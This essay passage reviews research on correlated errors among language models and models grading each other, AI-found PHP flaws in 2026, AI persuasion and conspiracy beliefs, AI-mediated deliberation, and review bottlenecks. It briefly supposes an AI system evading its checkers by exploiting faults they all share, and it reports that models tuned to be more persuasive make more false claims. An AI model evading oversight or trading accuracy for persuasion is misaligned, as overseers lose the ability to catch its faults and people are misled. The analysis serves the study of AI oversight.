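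Language models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked randomly among the three wrong answers. On a second set of 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the figure for 349 models was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

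Models from the same company agreed more often than models from different companies. But accurate models also tended to share errors, even if they came from different companies and had different designs. A buyer who chose the best model from each of three developers might therefore get much less independence than they expect.

The 60% figure cannot go directly into the formula as *c*, because it measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both fail, not how often both fail. Chance is also a low standard for comparison, since people who write exam questions try to make the wrong answers tempting. Some of the official answers are also wrong. Both sets of questions came from the MMLU collection or its successor, and Aryo Gema and colleagues estimated in 2024 that about 6.5% of MMLU's questions contained errors. If two good models both gave the right answer to a question whose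 official answer was wrong, they would seem to share a mistake, which may explain part of the agreement between accurate models.

Shared errors also affect how well models judge each other. When Kim and colleagues used models as graders, each one overrated models less accurate than itself, because it accepted wrong answers it would have given too. It underrated more accurate models, because it marked them down on questions it had got wrong itself. The second result is a problem for using weaker models to supervise stronger ones.

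In 2025, Shashwat Goel and colleagues used a different measure and also concluded that more capable models make more similar mistakes. The same year, Liwei Jiang and colleagues found that models give similar answers even to questions with no right answer. When they asked 25 models for a metaphor about time, most of the answers were versions of "time is a river" or "time is a weaver".

All of these models were answering ordinary questions. An AI system trying to evade its checkers could look for faults they all miss, so average error rates could make the checkers seem much safer than they are.

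### The PHP flaws of October 2026

Software security is a good test of the hopeful case because both attackers and defenders already use AI. In August 2026, the security firm Calif used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to find a serious flaw in PHP, a programming language used by around 70% of websites. OpenAI had funded the audit. The flaw could let an attacker run commands on a server without a password. Weeks later, Google's Wiz team independently found the same flaw and a second one, according to *PHP2Shell* (Constantin, 2026).

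Wiz searched independently of Calif but also used GPT-5.6 Sol, along with a Google model. If GPT-5.6 Sol tended to miss certain kinds of bugs, both teams might have missed them. Calif thought its own knowledge of PHP's history had mattered more than the model, and said that no model could yet find every bug from simple prompts.

The companies kept the flaws secret for about two months. PHP's maintainers led work on the fixes, while Cloudflare and others prepared to protect websites, according to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*. Word leaked before the fixes came out on 21 October. OffSeq's *PHP2Shell in the wild* (2026) reports that the firm's decoy servers received the first request resembling an attack about 16 hours before the release, and Amazon later found attempts from as early as 17 October. Hundreds of websites went offline as a precaution. Krazit (2026), in *How the security community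 found the PHP flaws*, called the process a model of cooperation in some ways but said it broke down "at the moment of truth".

Attackers also used AI. In *Hundreds of websites taken offline as concern grows over two PHP vulnerabilities*, Greig (2026) quotes a researcher who had seen people try to exploit the flaws with tools they had written with AI's help. Many of these early tools did not work on real websites. One obstacle was address space layout randomisation, an older defence that puts a program's data in unpredictable places in memory, so attackers do not know which addresses to target.

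By the afternoon of 26 October, nobody had publicly reported a successful attack on a real organisation, according to SC Media UK's *PHP2Shell exploitation confirmed, but mass attacks remain elusive*. One laboratory had recorded more than 50,000 attempts from 70 countries, but the confirmed successes were against a researcher's own decoys. By 28 October, GreyNoise's *PHP2SHELL Activity 2026* (2026) had counted 209,276 attempts and two successes, both against the firm's own vulnerable servers. Two other security firms withdrew reports that had linked successful attacks to the flaws. Some victims may not have noticed an attack or may have kept it quiet.

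In December, Irei (2026) asked in *PHP2Shell postmortem* whether the security industry had overreacted. As with the computer repairs before the year 2000, it is hard to tell how much harm the response prevented.

AI helped researchers find flaws that people had missed in PHP versions going back to 2012. Installing the fixes was much slower. On 22 October, about 41 million PHP services on the internet still used vulnerable versions and about 1 million used fixed ones, according to *Reports of PHP bug exploitation attempts grow* (Greig, 2026). Two weeks after the release, Kaspersky's *PHP2Shell* (2026) put the number of servers still without the update at nearly 30 million. If the two counts are comparable, only about a quarter of the vulnerable machines had received the fix.

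The older memory defence gave the rest some protection, but that may not last. Researchers at two security firms had already developed ways around the defence, though they did not release them. OpenAI tried to learn from the episode. Its five-stage plan for future flaws, described in *AI-found bugs are expected to rise* (Zorz, 2026), lets a project's maintainers decide who learns about a flaw first.

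The PHP case is good evidence that AI can speed up the response to faults that people can isolate and check. Researchers can prove that a software flaw exists by using it to break into a test machine, then install the fix and try the same attack again. Website owners have a reason to install the fix because they want to keep intruders out, and millions of them can use the same one.

Slow social harms offer few of these advantages. Suppose an AI auditor reported that a company's managers no longer made any important decisions. The managers could reply that they approved every recommendation and were free to reject any of them. No test would resolve the disagreement, and the company might be making more money than ever.

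### Persuasion and accuracy

People would have to reason together to correct a harm like that, and AI could improve or distort their reasoning. Persuasion is much easier to measure than good judgement, as with Bob's vote in Christiano's essay.

In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people in the United Kingdom. The models argued for positions on 707 political issues, and the researchers checked the accuracy of more than 466,000 of their claims. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive, and changing their instructions made them up to 27% more persuasive. Tailoring the arguments to each person made little difference.

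The most persuasive instruction was to give people a lot of facts and evidence, but many of the extra claims were false. With this instruction, the share of accurate claims from one version of GPT-4o fell from 78% to 62%. In general, the methods that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. A developer who selected models for persuasion alone could therefore unintentionally get a less truthful one.

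AI can also persuade people with the truth. In 2024, Thomas Costello and colleagues had 2,190 Americans talk to a version of GPT-4 that argued against a conspiracy theory they each believed. Their belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the effect lasted at least two months. A professional fact-checker judged 99.2% of a sample of the model's claims to be true.

In a 2026 paper, Costello and colleagues tested whether AI could also increase belief in conspiracy theories. More than 2,700 Americans discussed a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which argued either for or against it. The model was about as good at increasing belief as at reducing it, and people trusted AI more after it had promoted the theory. But it became much worse at promoting conspiracy theories when the researchers told it to use only accurate information. A further conversation that corrected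 the false claims also reversed the damage.

A rule that AI systems must be accurate could therefore give true beliefs an advantage, if companies adopted it and it worked outside experiments. But a company that earns money from persuasion has a reason to avoid such a rule. A conspiracy theory is also easier to check for accuracy than a claim such as "people still control the economy".

Everyday use seems less worrying. Lennart Luettgau and colleagues estimated in 2025 that 13% of eligible British voters had used AI to find information relevant to their vote in the week before the 2024 election. In randomised trials with 2,858 people, talking to AI improved political knowledge about as much as searching the internet, though it offered no advantage over search.

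### Help with deliberation

AI may be more useful for helping groups to agree. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind described the "Habermas Machine", an AI mediator named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a political question. One model drafts many group statements, and another predicts how each member would rank them. The system chooses a statement with broad support, then revises it after the members criticise it.

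More than 5,000 people in the United Kingdom took part in the experiments. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and groups were less divided after the discussion. The revised statements also took account of minority criticism. Such a system could shorten the decision stage of the response lag, especially if many groups could use it at the same time.

The Habermas Machine does not check facts. It chooses statements by how much people are likely to approve of them, and approval is only a proxy for a good decision. If everyone in a group wrongly believed that a harm was under control, the system could help them write a well-worded statement that repeated the error.

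People also have to be willing to use such systems. In 2025, Andreas Jungherr and Adrian Rauchfleisch published a survey experiment with 1,850 people in Germany. Participants were less willing to join a discussion run by AI than one run by humans, and expected the AI-run discussion to be lower in quality. Those with more positive views of AI were less reluctant. If the same happened when AI ran real discussions about AI, the people most worried about it might be the least likely to take part.

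### When people can't keep up with the checking

Most of these remedies still need people to check what AI produces, and AI can produce work much faster than people can check it. Sabin (2026), in *AI uncovers massive flaw in web's foundational code*, notes that many AI-generated reports of security flaws have turned out to be minor bugs or false alarms. Someone, often a volunteer, has to read them all to find the serious ones. In 2025, Daniel Stenberg, the lead developer of the widely used program curl, said that only about 5% of that year's reports had described real security flaws. The project stopped paying rewards for reports in January 2026, partly to discourage people from sending worthless ones written by AI.

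Programmers inside companies face a similar problem. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He and colleagues, July 2026) followed 802 developers at a firm that had ordered them to double their output with AI. Proposed code changes per developer doubled, and the share that the firm later reversed did not rise, which suggests that obvious mistakes did not become more common. But a firm reverses only the mistakes it notices, and if its reviewers had no more time than before, each change would have received half as much attention.

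In *AI in Science: Early Insights* (September 2026), Codreanu and colleagues conclude that as AI speeds up some stages of research, later stages such as testing and checking become the bottleneck. They surveyed 637 scientists in the United States and the United Kingdom, who said that AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. About 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, while about 25% said it had shrunk. These are the scientists' own estimates, and a longer list of ideas may be a sign of progress.

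More reviewers would help, but they are expensive, and there may be fewer of them if people lose the skills the work requires. It is cheaper to let AI do the reviewing too. In Christiano's argument, people automate the defence because AI has become too sophisticated for them to understand. A firm with a long queue of unchecked work could automate its reviewing much earlier, just to save time.
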